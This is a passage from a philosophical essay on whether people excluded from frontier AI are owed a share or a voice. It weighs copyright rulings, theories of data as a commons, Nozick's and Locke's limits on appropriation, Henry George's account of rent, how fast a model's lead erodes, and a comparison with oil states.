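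Other courts have reasoned differently. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days after the Bartz ruling, a second judge found for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence that its training harmed the market for their books. Both judges limited their rulings to the facts before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence by the startup Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work…* (2026). It had trained the tool on headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by Thomson Reuters editors. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of them, the ABA Journal reported.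 Nobody owns court opinions, so Ross lost over the part of its material that had an owner.

Madigan expects the decision to hurt chatbot developers too (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). But he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, and Ross's tool competed with the service it had copied from, while a chatbot may not. The larger test is the case the *New York Times* and other publishers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and OpenAI cites 20 outside briefs in its favour, including one from the US government (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The publishers deny giving anyone an implied licence to train on their articles, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI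 and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Lachlan Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) found the general question still open on 5 November.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet. He also calls individual rights "a poor fit" for the collective harm that some authors fear, in which machine-written books flood the market and depress the sales of human ones. Sag offers this as a reason to let developers train freely, but a collective harm could equally be a reason to look for a collective claim.

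### Furendal's digital commons

Furendal argues this way. He accepts that licences can work for identifiable creators. In 2022 users noticed that image generators often imitated the style of Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who had put his fantasy pictures online with unusually full descriptions. A developer could pay someone like him, as Adobe has paid people for short videos of everyday actions such as opening a door. Developers would have higher costs but would still own their models.

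Most people's data is harder to license. One person's posts and clicks are worth almost nothing until a company combines them with everyone else's, and Furendal notes that people who sell their own data through specialist firms mostly earn between $5 and $15 a month. He also doubts that users ever meaningfully agreed to the trade. Programmers have answered one another's questions on the forum Stack Overflow since 2008. When the company sold AI developers access to those answers, contributors protested, and the company pointed to a clause in its terms that made the answers its property. People who accepted that clause years earlier could not have known what they were giving away, much like Rousseau's poor when they accepted the rich men's laws.

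Furendal therefore prefers to treat data as a collective resource, a digital commons. On this view, companies that train on it are enclosing what people originally owned together. He calls this primitive accumulation, Marx's term for the seizures that gave the first capitalists their capital. He bases the claim to compensation on collective ownership rather than authorship, so it includes people who never wrote anything online. It also covers data left by people who have died, which no licensing scheme could pay for.

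Furendal moves too quickly from the value of data to its ownership. He shows that data is valuable only in large quantities, so no single contributor can claim much, but it doesn't follow that the contributors own it collectively. A language is also valuable only because many people speak it, yet a novelist needs no permission from the other speakers and owes them no royalties. Sceptics add that scraping a website takes nothing away from anyone, an objection that belongs with the comparison to land. Furendal himself concludes only that fair compensation is due. He says that taxes and a universal grant might provide it, and that public ownership would need a further argument.

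Risse, whose account of the earth as common property came up earlier, has tried to connect value to ownership. In *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), he treats data as patterns that people generate collectively. Suppose a retailer learns that customers who buy garden tools in March tend to move house by autumn. No customer produced this pattern alone, and the retailer only recorded it, so neither has a good claim to sole control. Risse concludes that control should by default be collective. The argument suits records of behaviour better than novels, which have individual makers. It also leaves open which collective should decide when the people in a dataset live in many countries.

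Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, start from the same idea, that data is socially produced, and argue that people should own it collectively and help govern the systems built on it. They propose data trusts, public audits and local AI councils. They also warn against "participation-washing", inviting people to take part without giving them power over the result. Their standard is demanding, but it requires that people have a voice, so it is met even when a council member is outvoted.

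### The scientific literature

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (P. K. G. Williams, 2026) makes a closer comparison with the enclosure of the English commons. Williams, of the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, writes for scientists who may not know the history. A local lord usually owned the common land, but villagers had rights to graze animals or gather firewood there. Between about 1600 and 1800, landowners turned most of it into private property, and the villagers lost those rights. Williams regards this as theft, but grants that the villagers had been desperately poor and that communities sometimes agreed to enclosure.

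Williams argues that every commons needs protection from defectors, who take its wealth for private gain, and from incompetents, whose contributions do more harm than good. He calls the AI companies "incomparable defectors". As evidence, he cites a 2025 analysis by Kandpal and Raffel, who estimated the cost of paying people to write the text that models learn from. They found that it would exceed every other cost of making a major model, even on assumptions that would understate the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by a factor of 400. Williams infers that the text accounts for most of the models' value and that the work inside the companies is incidental by comparison.

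The estimate measures what developers saved, which is a different quantity. A farmer who had to replace a season's rain with bottled water would pay far more than the crop would sell for, but nobody concludes that the farmer's work was incidental. When a product needs two ingredients that are useless alone, as with Able's labour and Infirm's permission, the cost of replacing one doesn't determine how to divide the proceeds.

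Williams concedes that "in a limited view" training leaves the existing commons untouched, since anyone can still read the papers. He therefore focuses much of his argument on the people who maintain the commons. Wikipedia recently banned nearly all contributions written with language models because so many were unacceptable, and researchers counted more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles from 2025. Volunteers and reviewers have to sort through this material, and some may give up. That would be a real loss whoever owns the literature, and it gives editors good reason to restrict submissions. It gives less support to a claim on the models themselves, since the people who submit such articles are mostly users of the models. Williams also acknowledges that AI has added to the commons, including many new mathematical results.

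He also objects that developers never obtained consent, but admits that nobody could poll "the collective authors of the entire internet". Filmer raised a similar difficulty. If training required every author's agreement, a university or a charity could not train a model either, however widely it shared the results. Scientists, unlike the villagers, also publish their work so that strangers will use it.

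Free software shows that people can give something to everyone and still set terms. Under the GNU General Public License, which Williams describes, anybody may use and change a program, but whoever distributes a version built on it must pass on the same freedoms. If a court decided that a model trained on such code was a version of it, a developer who distributed the model would have to share it on those terms. The contributors could then enforce that condition, but they still couldn't forbid training. Most scientific papers carry no such condition, and readers are free to use the ideas as long as they credit what they borrow.

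### Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's tree of knowledge

The most developed argument that inherited knowledge creates a debt comes from Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind but state that they don't speak for the company. Their July 2026 paper, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defends the view that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, meaning those that transform many aspects of life and can do enormous good. They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in how a technology is governed, which they think probably exists too. So they argue for a share or for access, which their employer could provide without giving up any control.

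They offer five arguments. First, where a technology is the best feasible way to meet basic needs, human rights may oblige whoever controls it to help until those needs are met. Second, beneficence requires people to do great good when the sacrifice is comparatively small. Third, it is unfair that survival depends so heavily on birthplace, when a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a rich country. Fourth, the rules of the world economy are coercive and unjust, so those who profit from them should help to put things right. None of these four depends on what AI is made of, so they would apply equally to a company that had invented everything from nothing. Only the remaining argument, about the global tree of knowledge, bears on premise 4.

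One of the tree's two branches is the historical stock of knowledge, from toolmaking to the logic of Leibniz and Boole that computers now use. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh regard science as a practice that runs across generations for the common benefit. They borrow the norm of communalism from the sociologist Robert Merton, which holds that people who draw on shared knowledge should also add to it. People usually do this by publishing their findings, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think publishing is sometimes too dangerous, because the findings could help an attacker, and often not enough. In those cases, a developer can give back through useful services or by reinvesting in the education and health of the people who keep science going.

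The other branch consists of everyone who supports the production of knowledge today. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh name miners, teachers, transport workers and the taxpayers who fund laboratories. Under a principle of fair reciprocity, everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, and those who contribute more should get more. Developers pay salaries, taxes and suppliers, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments reach everyone fairly.

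Public research and schooling belong mainly to this branch, and governments have been able to set terms for both. The American Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, for example, lets universities own inventions they make with federal money but reserves a free licence for the government. Governments set no such terms for the published theorems and methods that AI developers rely on, because they funded that research to give it away. Schooling gives stronger grounds for complaint. An engineer schooled at Indian taxpayers' expense who now works in San Francisco pays income tax to the United States. Indian taxpayers may reasonably feel short-changed, but their grievance applies equally to banks and any other firms that hire such engineers.

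Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that fishers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands may have contributed nothing to frontier AI. They suggest two ways to include these people. If natural resources belong to all humankind, as Paine and Steiner held, everyone has a claim whenever somebody uses them. Even if they don't, nobody can trace who contributed what, so the best practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits.

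The appeal to resources gives everyone a claim, but only a small one. Developers buy their chips, power and sites from people who already hold title to the materials, and under Steiner's scheme the debt covers only the value of the resource in its natural state. If the minerals in a $30,000 chip were worth $30 in the ground, humankind would have a claim to $30, and the same rule would apply to any other product containing minerals, such as a washing machine. Once a debt exists, the difficulty of tracing contributions is a good reason for paying broadly, but it doesn't show that an islander who contributed nothing is among those owed.

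### Goods meant for everyone

The Catholic Church holds that everyone has a claim, without tracing who contributed. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on artificial intelligence, Pope Leo XIV (2026) restates the old principle of the universal destination of goods. The principle holds that God gave the goods of the earth to the entire human family, so every person has a right to use them. Leo extends it to immaterial and cultural goods, and names patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He writes that when these stay in a few hands "without adequate forms of sharing and access", this contradicts their purpose.

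This defends the bolder half of premise 4. Leo counts algorithms among the common goods because of whom they are meant for, regardless of what their makers contributed. He treats private property as a genuine right, but one "always subordinate" to the universal destination of goods, so an owner holds things partly on behalf of others. This resembles Grotius's view that the old common right survives within private property, except that Grotius's right revives only in extreme need. The obvious weakness is that people who don't believe in a divine gift need some other reason to think that a new algorithm has a destination.

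Unlike Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Leo also asks for a voice in decisions. He bases this on subsidiarity, the Church's principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. He argues that in the digital world the highest level of decision-making is now the large technology companies, not the state. He wants independent checks, openness about algorithms, fair access to data and a way to appeal. He says states should ensure that schools, local communities and associations can contribute to decisions, because "we cannot allow a handful of actors to dictate these processes on their own". These groups would share responsibility for the decisions, but he gives none of them the power to stop the others.

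Gardels reports in *Pope Leo* that the pope presented the document with Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, standing beside him. Gardels reads the document as support for giving everyone capital of their own before any redistribution through taxes. He works for an institute that promotes that policy, and the passages he quotes on just distribution are compatible with several other policies.

### Debts that nobody agreed to

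Nozick denied that people owe an enforceable debt for benefits they never asked for. He imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system and assigns each resident one day a year to run the entertainment. He thought a man who had enjoyed the broadcasts through his open window did not have to take his turn, even if he had gained more from them than he would lose by working for a day. By the same reasoning, he wrote, we owe society no "general floating debt" for the language and institutions we inherited from people long forgotten.

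Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike the passive man at the window, make an industrial effort to extract commercial value from public knowledge. This answers part of the objection, since nobody forced the benefit on the developers. But seeking out something offered free of charge doesn't by itself create a debt, just as a commuter who picks up a free newspaper every morning has no duty to write for it.

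The reply works better if it relies on the norm of communalism. In 2017 Google published the design of the Transformer, on which current language models are based, and its competitors built on it. Researchers published such work expecting that others would publish too. A company that took full advantage of this openness and then stopped publishing has been unfair to those who kept publishing, even if it broke no contract. But its obligation is fairly specific. The company owes it to other researchers, and the natural way to meet it is to publish. It would take another argument to show that the company owes a payment to the whole world.

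The two philosophers also observe that Nozick was writing about enforceable debts, and that a person may have a real duty to contribute even if nobody may force them. That is true, but if the duty is only one of conscience, developers can decide for themselves how and when to honour it, and people excluded from a share, access or a say can only ask. Anyone who wants to tax developers on this ground has to reject Nozick's view of enforcement outright. Many people do reject it, since most states tax residents who never agreed to pay.

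Nozick's question about who is owed is harder to answer. Leibniz and Boole are dead, and people alive today inherited the historical stock of knowledge, just as the developers did. Co-heirs have equal claims on an estate, but if one of them makes something from a part that all of them can still use, it isn't obvious that the others have lost anything they could claim compensation for.

### If every invention is common

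A further objection to all these arguments is that every invention relies on inherited knowledge, public schools and materials from the ground. If this makes frontier AI common property, then aspirin and the bicycle are common property too, and nobody has ever rightfully owned a new product.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh restrict their claim to transformational technologies, which seems to exclude crosswords. But their tree of knowledge argument doesn't support this restriction, because a crossword draws on inherited language at least as heavily as a steam engine draws on inherited physics. The restriction comes from their other arguments, about how much good a technology could do and how badly people need it. The scale of AI training does little to justify it either. Developers use far more of the common stock than the inventor of the bicycle did, which might justify a larger claim against them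 but would still leave a smaller claim against the inventor.

The better response is to accept the conclusion for shares and reject it for vetoes. It isn't absurd to think that all producers owe a little to the society that made their work possible. Furendal quotes Philippe Van Parijs, a leading advocate of basic income, who describes the taxes that fund it as fees producers pay for using what everyone has collectively received. On that view, AI developers owe more than most firms only because they gain more. A veto can't be extended to everyone in the same way, because if using inherited knowledge required the consent of all who inherited it, one person's refusal could have stopped the bicycle from being made. So none of the arguments from common ingredients supports a veto for excluded people in general. Those who do have a veto over an ingredient, such as Thomson Reuters over its headnotes,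 hold it as private owners.

Most inventions also become common property in time. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) point out that patents and copyrights expire, returning knowledge to the public, and use this to argue that citizens should have access to AI built on public knowledge. A patent is an explicit exchange in which the inventor must publish how the invention works and in return can exclude others from it for about twenty years.

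Secrets have no such term. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it in their bags and under the surgical drapes. Doctors elsewhere had to wait until 1723, when Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, published a similar device. A developer that keeps its weights secret likewise has no obligation to release them after twenty years, or ever. Competitors may catch up much sooner, and now tend to do so within months, but like Palfijn they have to work it out for themselves.

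## Testing the comparison with land and natural resources

Nobody made land, nobody can produce more of it, one person's use of a plot gets in the way of another's, and it doesn't go out of date. Unlike Palfijn, who could make his own forceps, a farmer shut out of a valley can't make another. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 for land can still doubt that they apply to something without these features.

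### Found or made

Paine argued that owners of farmland owed rent for the ground because they hadn't made it. A frontier model doesn't exist until somebody builds it, so its developer has a stronger case for exclusive control than a landowner does.

The best-known example is Nozick's medical researcher, who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy and sells it only on his own terms. Some patients may go without, but he has taken nothing from them, because they can still buy the chemicals and the drug wouldn't exist without him. Nozick compared him with the only surgeon who can perform a particular operation. The surgeon has to eat to keep working, but buying groceries doesn't give other shoppers a claim on his operations.

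Nozick judged an owner by what he had taken from other people, however badly they needed what he held. Someone who fences the only water hole in a desert leaves travellers worse off than if he had never come, so Nozick would not let him charge whatever he liked. But he would let a medical researcher set his own terms for a new drug, because other people can still get the materials it was made from. By this test, a developer that withholds a model is in the researcher's position as long as other people can still get the training text, the published methods and the chips.

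Nozick also imagined someone who finds a useful substance in an out-of-the-way place and takes all of it. At first this deprives nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so he thought the finder's right might have to weaken. Similarly, he thought that a person who invents a device independently should be free to use and sell it, and that a patent should last roughly as long as others would have taken to invent the device on their own.

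These limits matter more in AI than in most fields, because competitors tend to match a leading model within months. A twenty-year monopoly would deprive them of something they would soon have built. Secrecy gives a developer no such monopoly, so Nozick's reasoning supports a developer's control of its own weights. It wouldn't support a patent or licensing rule that kept capable newcomers from training their own models.

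The nineteenth-century American economist Henry George was stricter in *On Patents and Copyrights*. He had once defended both patents and copyrights, but in 1888 he withdrew his support for patents. He argued that a man who makes a wheelbarrow owns it but may not stop others from making similar ones, even if they got the idea from him. "Discovery can give no right of ownership," he wrote, because whatever someone discovers was already there. On this view, a company may own the weights it has trained but has no right to stop a competitor from using the same training technique.

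### The river and the power plant

Nozick's researcher does nothing wrong only because his chemicals stay plentiful. Furendal, who views data as a commons, reports the objection that training data stays plentiful too, since a company that scrapes a website doesn't stop anyone else from scraping it. The sceptic compares data to a river on which AI companies build hydroelectric plants. The sceptic argues that the companies own the electricity and have earned it by cleaning and labelling the data and paying people to correct the models' answers, while the water still flows to anyone who wants to build another plant.

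*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) supports the sceptic. It argues that the leading companies never had much of an advantage in data, since models learn mostly from public web pages, digitised books and code that any team can process. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million. DeepSeek's real costs were probably much higher, because figures for a single training run usually leave out earlier experiments and buying chips, but it evidently had enough data to compete.

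Furendal replies that the early companies had an opportunity that later ones will not have. The early companies have already used most of the good human writing online. Later companies would have to train on text that other models wrote, which may lead to "model collapse", a build-up of errors from one generation of models to the next. AI-generated pages are also filling the web, and AI is taking readers and income from the news sites that paid people to write well. Writing from before about 2022 will remain, but Furendal doubts that people will keep adding to it as they did.

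Research from 2026 supports only part of this reply. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies collapse in a simplified mathematical setting and proves that models drift ever further from the original data if each generation learns only from the output of the last. Keeping even 1% of real data changes that result. By contrast, *Context Collapse* (2026) describes theoretical work in which as little as 0.1% of synthetic (model-generated) data can stop a model from improving. It also notes a complaint that researchers use "collapse" for several different failures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

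Developers get good results from synthetic text when they prepare it carefully. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) cites tests on more than 1,000 models in which a mixture with about 30% synthetic text made training substantially faster. Its own method avoids collapse by always mixing in original text.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models entirely on synthetic text. They used other models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens (words or pieces of words), into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. They then compared three small models that had the same design and used about the same computing power. The one trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions, than the two trained on Wikipedia articles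 or educational documents.

So a newcomer can do a lot with a small amount of clean human writing. But these models were tiny by frontier standards, and they did worse on tests of broad web knowledge. The models that wrote the synthetic text were also trained on the wider web, so a newcomer can skip the scraping only because someone else has done it. Furendal suggests in a footnote that if everyone owned the original data, everyone arguably owns the AI-generated data derived from it. That would follow only if ownership of data carries over to what is made from it, which he hasn't shown.

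His point about timing is stronger than his point about collapse. *It's All Training* reports that some site owners now block scrapers, so later entrants will have to pay for text that the first companies took freely, or do without it. The early companies resemble settlers who had first pick of the farmland. They have a cost advantage, but they haven't used up the text.

### Whether use requires keeping others out

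Developers can defend their use of data by pointing out that everyone can use it at once, but the same would be true of a model's weights if everyone had copies. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin made this kind of argument against intellectual property in general, and Chatterjee (2022) sets it out clearly in *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons*.

Shiffrin begins with Locke's claim that God gave the earth to everyone for their use. An apple can feed one person only if the rest go without it, so there has to be some way for common things to become private. Labour can make them private, but only because people need a way to do this. An idea can serve everyone at once and does more good the further it spreads, so this reason for letting anyone take things out of the commons doesn't apply to it.

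In *Lockean Intellectual Property Refuted*, Błaszczyk reaches the same conclusion by arguing from scarcity. Once an inventor has published an idea, he can keep others from using it only by force or by a law that makes the idea artificially scarce. Force would violate other people's self-ownership, and a law requires a government, which Locke's original owners didn't have.

Chatterjee thinks Shiffrin's argument defeats patents but not copyright. A patent holder can stop people from using a device even if they invented it independently, whereas copyright only forbids copying. An author's copyright therefore doesn't take away anything other people could have written themselves. Trade secrets resemble copyright because the law allows competitors to discover a secret independently or by taking the product apart. If Chatterjee is right, a developer that keeps its weights secret hasn't removed anything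 from the commons.

Shiffrin could answer that an idea joins the commons as soon as someone thinks of it, no matter who. Chatterjee notes that Shiffrin's reading of Locke gives unusual weight to common ownership. Readers who start from self-ownership will see less reason to ask whether exclusion was necessary. In either case, the argument extends only to weights and techniques. It doesn't show that anyone is entitled to free answers from a model, because producing them takes chips, and one person's use of a chip leaves less for others.

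A few uses of AI do depend on excluding others. A model that finds flaws in software helps a hospital more while criminals lack it, which is roughly why Anthropic restricted Mythos. But this reason weakens once the hospital has fixed the flaws, and although it justifies excluding attackers, it has no bearing on who should receive the income.

Most defenders of intellectual property would answer Shiffrin by appealing to incentives. They argue that people won't create or invent things if others can "just swoop in and make copies", as Johnson (2012) puts it before questioning the argument. A developer that spent billions on training and then had to hand over the weights on the first day could charge little more than the cost of running them. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) lend this some support in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, where they calculate, on simplified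 assumptions about demand and pricing, that the race to build better models leads to too little investment.

The incentive argument is a good reason for some exclusive control, but it changes what kind of right the developer has. Locke's farmer has a natural right to his crop, whereas on this argument the public allows exclusive control to get more inventions. The public may therefore ask how much control is enough and consider other rewards. Błaszczyk points out that a state could pay creators and leave their work free for everyone to use.

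### How long a lead lasts

A fertile field stays fertile and may still profit its owner's grandchildren. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly AI models lose their advantage by following weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a line of code. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost.

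The market grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, so a model still on sale at the end of that year earned roughly as much as before, even though it had lost its lead. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and a large company that has built its systems around one model will switch more slowly. Even so, if land had lost its advantage this fast, people would have worried much less about who claimed it first.

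A model's short commercial life also limits how far the need for incentives can justify exclusive control. Developers announce a model's retirement after a median of eleven months, when its share has fallen to a fortieth of its peak, and stop offering it after sixteen. After that, keeping its weights secret does little to help recover the cost of training it. Secrecy may still protect techniques that newer models use, or keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them.

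Companies outlast their models, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses only about 40% to 50% of its value each year. Competition may erode even this advantage. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds no sign that the gap between open-weight and closed models is widening. It cites one programmer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The paper suggests that developers will need to rely on distribution, their own data and customer relationships.

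*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar split, in which basic use of a model sells much like a commodity while companies continue to earn more from things that go with it. For example, customers who have connected their software to one provider's tools must rework those connections before leaving.

### The parts that resemble land

Behind the models are assets that have more in common with land. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, argues that the important ones are data centres, chip supplies, energy contracts and reserves of capital, and that AI now looks more like heavy industry than software. These assets differ a good deal among themselves:

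| Part of frontier AI | Found or made | Does one use leave less for others? | Can others get more of it? | How long does the advantage last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Made | No | Yes, by training an equally good model | Months |
| Chips | Made | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Five or six years in company accounts |
| Power | Made, from natural sources | Yes | Yes, with new plants and lines | As long as the plant or contract |
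| Sites | Found, then improved | Yes | Not in the best places | Indefinitely |
| Minerals | Found | Yes | Only by finding new deposits | Until someone uses them up |
| Early lead with customers | Made | Partly | With difficulty | Uncertain |

Chips most resemble Nozick's water hole when they are scarce. He held that a person who may not appropriate all the drinkable water may not buy it all either. A developer that leased so many chips that nobody else could train a model would therefore have taken something from others, even if it paid full price. But Nozick thought a buyer would almost never acquire the whole supply of something scarce, because each purchase makes the rest more expensive. Chips also differ from a desert's water because manufacturers can make more of them.

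Sites and power are scarce in a more lasting way. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses land and energy as AI inputs that owners can't easily move abroad or replace. It also mentions that the value of a natural resource is hard to separate from the value of what people have built on it. A data centre's site may be valuable because of a river and a cool climate, which nobody made, or because of a power line that local customers paid for. Those customers have a better claim to the line's value than people on another continent do.

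Minerals resemble land most closely, and the law on the seabed and the Moon, which a later section discusses, deals with them directly. But they account for very little of the price of a chip. An early lead with customers is much less like land, because people create it, but it can be worth a great deal. Timcke compares today's low AI prices with those of railways and telephone networks, whose owners kept prices down until people depended on the service. Whether AI companies can raise prices later depends on how easily their customers can still leave.

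### Wages, interest and rent

Henry George's economics helps to separate the land-like part of a company's income from the rest. George, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), divided what a community produces into wages for labour, interest for capital and rent for land. By capital he meant things that people have made and use to produce more. Rent is what owners receive for exclusive control of natural opportunities, and George called it "the price of monopoly". He put the relationship as an equation:

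Produce = Rent + Wages + Interest

George calculated a field's rent by comparing the field with the poorest land in use, which costs nothing. If a worker can grow 20 sacks of grain there and 30 on a better field with the same effort and tools, the owner of the better field can charge 10 sacks in rent. So workers gain nothing from rising production if rent rises just as much.

George also recognised income that fits none of these headings. In *Of Spurious Capital and of Profits Often Mistaken for Interest*, a chapter of the same book, he described how James I gave a favourite the exclusive right to make gold and silver thread. The profits came from the king's favour, not from skill or capital. George put income from patents in the same class, along with the money a railway could extract from a small town by threatening to bypass it.

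Consider an invented AI company with sales of $50 billion a year. It spends $20 billion on electricity, supplies and replacing worn-out chips, and $9 billion on computing to train new models. That leaves $21 billion. Suppose that staff and managers earn $8 billion of this, which is wages. Investors have put in $60 billion and could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk, so $6 billion is interest, including a payment for risk that George would have listed separately. The company also owns a site with cheap power, and the same operation on the poorest site in use would cost $2 billion more. That $2 billion is rent. The last $5 billion is monopoly profit, which the company earns because customers will pay extra for a model that nobody else can offer:

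21 = 8 + 6 + 2 + 5

If a competitor then publishes equally good weights and the company's sales fall to $45 billion, the monopoly profit disappears but the rent remains.

Economists now often call both the $2 billion and the $5 billion rent, because the company would have offered its services without either. But on George's view, or Steiner's, the excluded can claim a share of the $2 billion because nobody made the advantage that produces it. The $5 billion, by contrast, comes from something the company built. George's objection to patents suggests that the remedy for a monopoly is to let others compete, which would lower prices for the excluded but give them no share.

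However, the larger sum may matter more. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which simulates the British economy, finds that competition eliminates ordinary returns on machines and that the lasting surplus comes from control of AI models. It notes that more competition between AI models would shrink this surplus too, and leave nothing to tax.

Nobody can work out these amounts from a company's accounts. If most AI ventures fail, investors may fund new ones only if the successful ones earn what looks like a large surplus. Timcke also observes that the leading companies are still making enormous losses, which means much of their monopoly profit is money that investors hope the companies will earn later.

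### A title from labour when AI does the work

Developers can say they earned their models by working on them, as Locke's farmer earned his field. But AI does a growing share of that work. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

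Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the code, and they supervised the work that Claude led. The 26% is a rough estimate because the company's own models supplied the ratings behind it. If it is about right, people led nearly three quarters of the work, down from almost all of it in February.

Locke thought a man could own the product of work he hadn't done himself. He counted "the Turfs my Servant has cut" as his own, along with the grass his horse had eaten. A developer could claim the code Claude writes in the same way. But a man owns what his horse gathers because he already owns the horse, and Anthropic's claim to Claude's work likewise depends on its claim to Claude. That claim depends in turn on the people who built earlier versions and the materials they used. As AI does more of the work on each new model, the developer's claim depends less on anyone's labour and more on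 what it already owned.

The law can assign ownership without relying on labour. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) recommends the rule of accession, by which the owner of a thing also owns what comes from it, as a farmer owns the calf of his cow. He would apply it to AI systems traceable to their makers, and would often give untraceable systems to whoever first takes control of them. He defends these rules as efficient because they encourage investment and make someone answerable for what the system does. This may be a good defence, but it is another argument from incentives, so the public can again ask for something in return.

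Weakening the developer's claim doesn't strengthen anyone else's. If nobody's labour produced a model, it might be unowned, and under Fagan's rule for untraceable systems the first taker could keep it. But the developer loses its best reply to people who ask for a share, which was that it had done the work and they hadn't.

### The comparison with oil states

Automation may also weaken people's position regardless of who made what. A government funded by taxes needs its citizens to earn money, so it has reason to educate them and to listen when they object. It has less reason to do so if it can pay its soldiers and officials with oil revenue. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

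In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict something similar for AI. If machines do most of the work, companies and governments will have less reason to invest in people, and workers will gain little by threatening to strike. Timcke describes an early stage of this when he writes that "capital is gaining access to skill without granting labour access to capital".

The comparison with oil is imperfect because oil states usually own their oil, while most income from AI goes first to private companies, which governments would have to tax. These companies also need paying customers, many of whom today are people with jobs or firms that employ them. The evidence about oil is also disputed. In a 2011 study that covered much longer national histories than earlier studies, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries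 less democratic.

If the comparison holds even partly, it gives excluded people a reason to seek a voice while others still depend on their work. That reason would apply equally if developers had invented everything themselves, without drawing on any commons. Norway, the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic, had already had an elected parliament for more than 150 years when it made its first big discovery in 1969.

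## Measuring whether the excluded are left worse off

Under Locke's proviso, developers can defend exclusive control without anyone's consent by arguing that others still have "enough, and as good" and so have lost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* explains why libertarians don't also require consent. They think private ownership greatly benefits people, and that having to ask permission first would put those benefits at risk.

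Locke's example of a harmless taking was a man drinking from a river, who leaves others as much water as they could want. Few takings are that harmless, so for most we have to decide which losses count and what to compare the excluded people's situation with.

### Which losses count

In an example of Nozick's, someone who takes a grain of sand from Coney Island ends everyone else's liberty to use that grain but leaves them plenty of others. Land runs out, however, and Nozick set out an argument that seems to make the proviso impossible to meet. Whoever takes the last free plot breaks the proviso, because the next arrival has nothing left to take. The person who took the second-to-last plot therefore broke it too, because the only plot left was one that nobody could rightfully take. The same reasoning applies to everyone who took land earlier, including the first person to do so.

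Nozick avoided the backward argument by distinguishing between losing the chance to acquire something and losing the use of something one had been using freely. He counted only the loss of use, and he allowed a taker to compensate for it. De Jasay, in his essay for Econlib, accepts the backward argument without this distinction, and remarks that a well-paid job may not console someone who can no longer become an owner. He treats this as a reason to drop the proviso, but it could equally be a reason to count the lost chance.

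Nozick also refused to count losses from competition. If someone gathers driftwood that anyone could have taken, makes chairs from it and undersells the local carpenter, the carpenter has no complaint under the proviso, even if he has to close his shop. By the same rule, a translator who loses her clients to a chatbot has no complaint. The rule is sensible when people who lose their work can find other work and everybody gets cheaper goods. It would be much harder to defend if AI undersold people at nearly everything they do, because their liberty to work would then be worth very little.

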